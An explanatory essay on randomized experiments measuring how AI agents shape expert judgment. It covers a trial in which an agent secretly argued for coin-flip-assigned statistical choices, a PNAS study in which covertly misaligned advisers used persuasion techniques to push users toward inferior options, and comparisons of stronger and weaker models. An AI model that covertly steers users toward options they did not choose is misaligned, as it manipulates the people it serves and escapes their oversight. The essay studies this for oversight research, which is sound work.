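Much expert work involves choosing between two defensible options, so there is no error to plant. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, published on 27 October 2026, describes a common assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the expert makes the decisions that matter. In the accompanying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another.

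Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40% had enrolled. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, and otherwise to drop it. To estimate the effect, the analysts had to make four decisions:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
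- whether to compare farms before and after enrolment (difference-in-differences) or to compare enrolled with other farms directly and adjust for their differences;
- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the full membership;
- whether to weight every farm equally or by how much it produced.

They then recommended what the board should do. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the issue and argue for its assigned side as well as it honestly could. It was not allowed to invent data or hide results, and it could abandon that side if the data clearly contradicted it.

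On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives rates of 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for the choice of farms.

Without any influence, the coin would have matched people's choices half the time. The paper's main result is therefore a difference between two arms. Let *a* be the share who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when it favours B. The effect of the agent's preference is *a* − *b*. With equal numbers in both arms, the share who follow the agent is the average of *a* and 1 − *b*:

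share who follow = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) / 2

A difference of 72 percentage points means that 0.5 + 0.36, or 86%, of people follow the agent. For example, say the agent favours A for 50 people and the other option for another 50. If 43 people in the first group and 7 in the second choose A, the shares are 86% and 14%. If A is the more popular option regardless of the advice, the counts might be 48 and 12. The shares are then 96% and 24%, but the difference is still 72 points and 86 of the 100 people still follow the agent. Random assignment therefore removes the problem that people may have agreed with the AI from the start.

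If no analyst went against the agent's advice just to defy it, the 72 points are also the share of decisions in which the coin flip determined the analyst's choice. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whatever the agent advised. The agent agreed with that choice by chance in half of those cases, which adds the remaining 14 points.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four estimates:

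| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending against one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching after taking a side | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The result for the final recommendation is much weaker. According to 凤凰网, 54% of participants recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, and 36% when the agent opposed it. A trial would need about 115 people per arm to reliably detect a difference of that size. This one had about 25, so the result is compatible with either no direct effect or a substantial one.

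The indirect effect seems to have been larger. The agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but the result is plausible because each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the recommendation depended largely on whether the estimate was above or below the board's threshold.

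The switching result comes from 38 cases in which the analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. The agent argued against two parts of the plan, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". With so few cases, the 60% is imprecise, but the gap between the two rates is too large to be due to chance.

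Such early commitments were unusual. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent therefore often supplied an opinion where the participant had none, instead of overturning one.

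### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the analysts explained each decision without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices correctly. But 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

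Participants' confidence also did not indicate how much the agent had influenced them. Those who followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for those who resisted at least once. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have identified the participants who were most affected.

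Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, though the explanations are weaker evidence of self-deception than they may appear. The questions were about why the analyst had preferred one option to the other, and "the agent suggested it" is not a reason to prefer yield per hectare. Someone who was persuaded by a good argument can honestly give that argument as their own reason.

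An older experiment, described in The Transmitter, shows this more clearly. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. In both experiments, only random assignment could show the influence, because participants could not say what they would have decided otherwise.

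### The trial's limits

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late lets researchers see early results and then choose the analysis that makes their findings look best. That is very unlikely to explain a 72-point effect with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. It would be more of a concern for the smaller effects, but the researchers do not claim those as firm findings.

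It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary work. The agent had explicit instructions to take a side, and the study used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. People working on their own data, with their reputation at stake, might resist more.

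However, even when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it would usually push different analysts in the same direction. Suppose two analysts would agree on a decision half the time if they worked alone, and that each independently follows the agent 86% of the time. If their agents favour the same option, they will agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A board that hired both analysts for independent opinions would get opinions that were much less independent than it expected.

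### When deference is reasonable

The trial measures deference, meaning how much the agent's preference changes what people decide, but not miscalibration. Overreliance requires wrong advice, and neither option here was wrong. An analyst who followed the agent all four times made no identifiable mistake, and the data don't show whether the right effect would have been 0 points, 30 or 72. Zero would be ideal only for someone who knew about the coin flip, and no participant suspected it.

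Deference can be sensible if the agent is likely to choose better than the operator, or if the choice matters too little to justify the time. Here all four choices mattered, since any of them could push the estimate across the board's threshold. The agent may well know better than an analyst which statistical method suits the data. But neither could learn from the data whether the board cares about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, so the sensible course would be to ask the board or report both figures. Participants followed the agent 92% of the time on the productivity measure and 82% of the time on the method. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they deferred less where the agent was less likely to know better.

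The trial also gives a reason to rely on the agent for other parts of the job. Six of the 11 analysts who worked without AI made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. According to 凤凰网, the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may also have differed from the others in skill. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, report that people who delegated more got further with the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Whether deferring to an agent helps depends on how well it has done at that particular kind of decision.

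The paper doesn't settle whether the analysts deferred to the agent or were persuaded by good arguments. But if an analyst would have found the opposite argument equally persuasive, being persuaded is not evidence that the chosen option is better. The agent was honest, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick reports that the researchers suggest agents should present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Either change could be tested in the same way, by checking whether the 72 points shrink.

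A randomised experiment can measure harmful reliance if one option is worse by design. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues used this approach in a September 2026 experiment in *PNAS*. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. One AI adviser was neutral, while two others secretly promoted an inferior option, one of them using established persuasion techniques.

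The two misaligned advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. Unlike the 72 points in Anthropic's trial, these shifts are errors, at least by the standard the researchers built into the scenarios. The results do not show how people respond when most advice is good, because two of the three advisers were working against the user.

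### Stronger and weaker models

A third design randomly assigns work to a stronger or a weaker model, without telling the operator which, and compares how often operators accept the results. It requires good evidence that one model is better than the other at this kind of work, but not a correct answer for each output. If operators accept both models' results equally often, they either cannot see the difference in quality or do not act on it.

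Experimenters have long compared operators' trust in artificial aids set to different levels of reliability. A comparison of real models would include the subtle errors and fluent explanations that operators meet in practice. It would work for research plans or market analyses, where experts may agree that one model is generally better even if they disagree about many individual outputs.

The closest example is an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents bought and sold goods for volunteers. *Project Deal* describes how Claude asked each volunteer what they wanted to trade and at what price, then wrote their agent's instructions from the answers. Some agents ran on Opus and others on Haiku, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports a clear difference in the prices the two models obtained, but participants rated the fairness of their deals at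 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Of 28 people who had used both models in different runs, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

These volunteers apparently could not tell which agent had served them better. But they rated deals after the agents had made them, so the experiment measured satisfaction rather than acceptance. A person who sees only their own deal also has little to compare it with, whereas a developer reviewing code can at least run it.

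*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes closer in the behaviour it measures. Participants saw three AI advisers, identified only by randomly assigned colours, respond to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision and the reasons that followed from the participant's own values, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants could then pick one adviser, or none, for each of three roles in new tasks: giving advice, writing a message for the participant to check, and acting on the participant's behalf. The differences between the advisers were known in advance, as the design requires, but they were in values, not capability. Neither experiment fully tests whether operators accept more of a better model's work.

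Such a test would have its own ambiguities. A stronger model may also write more persuasively, so acceptance could rise even if operators noticed no difference in correctness. If both models are much better than the operator, accepting everything from both may be the best policy, so equal acceptance rates would not be a fault. Like a correlation between trust and reliability, a difference in acceptance gives some information about resolution but cannot show whether operators trust both models too much.

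### How much data the three designs need

The outcome of a planted error is known at once, so operators can get feedback within seconds. Measuring a catch rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 planted errors of each kind that matters, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 320. The catch rate depends more on the operator than on the system, so it can remain valid after a model update if the new model makes similar mistakes. If the new model's mistakes are subtler, the old planted errors will be too easy.

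Tests that randomise the AI's stated preference don't require data on outcomes. Fifty people making four decisions each were enough to measure a very large effect, but measuring a modest effect on a single decision takes more than 200 people. Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one takes about 250 outputs from each if acceptance rates differ by 10 percentage points (75% against 85%), and about 900 from each if they differ by 5 (80% against 85%). The comparison also requires scored cases or expert judgements to establish which model is better on similar work, though these can come from a separate sample.

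In both randomised designs, the arms should run at the same time. A change to the interface or the mix of tasks will then affect both arms, so the comparison stays fair. But if a test compares two models and a developer replaces one of them halfway through, their ranking may no longer hold.
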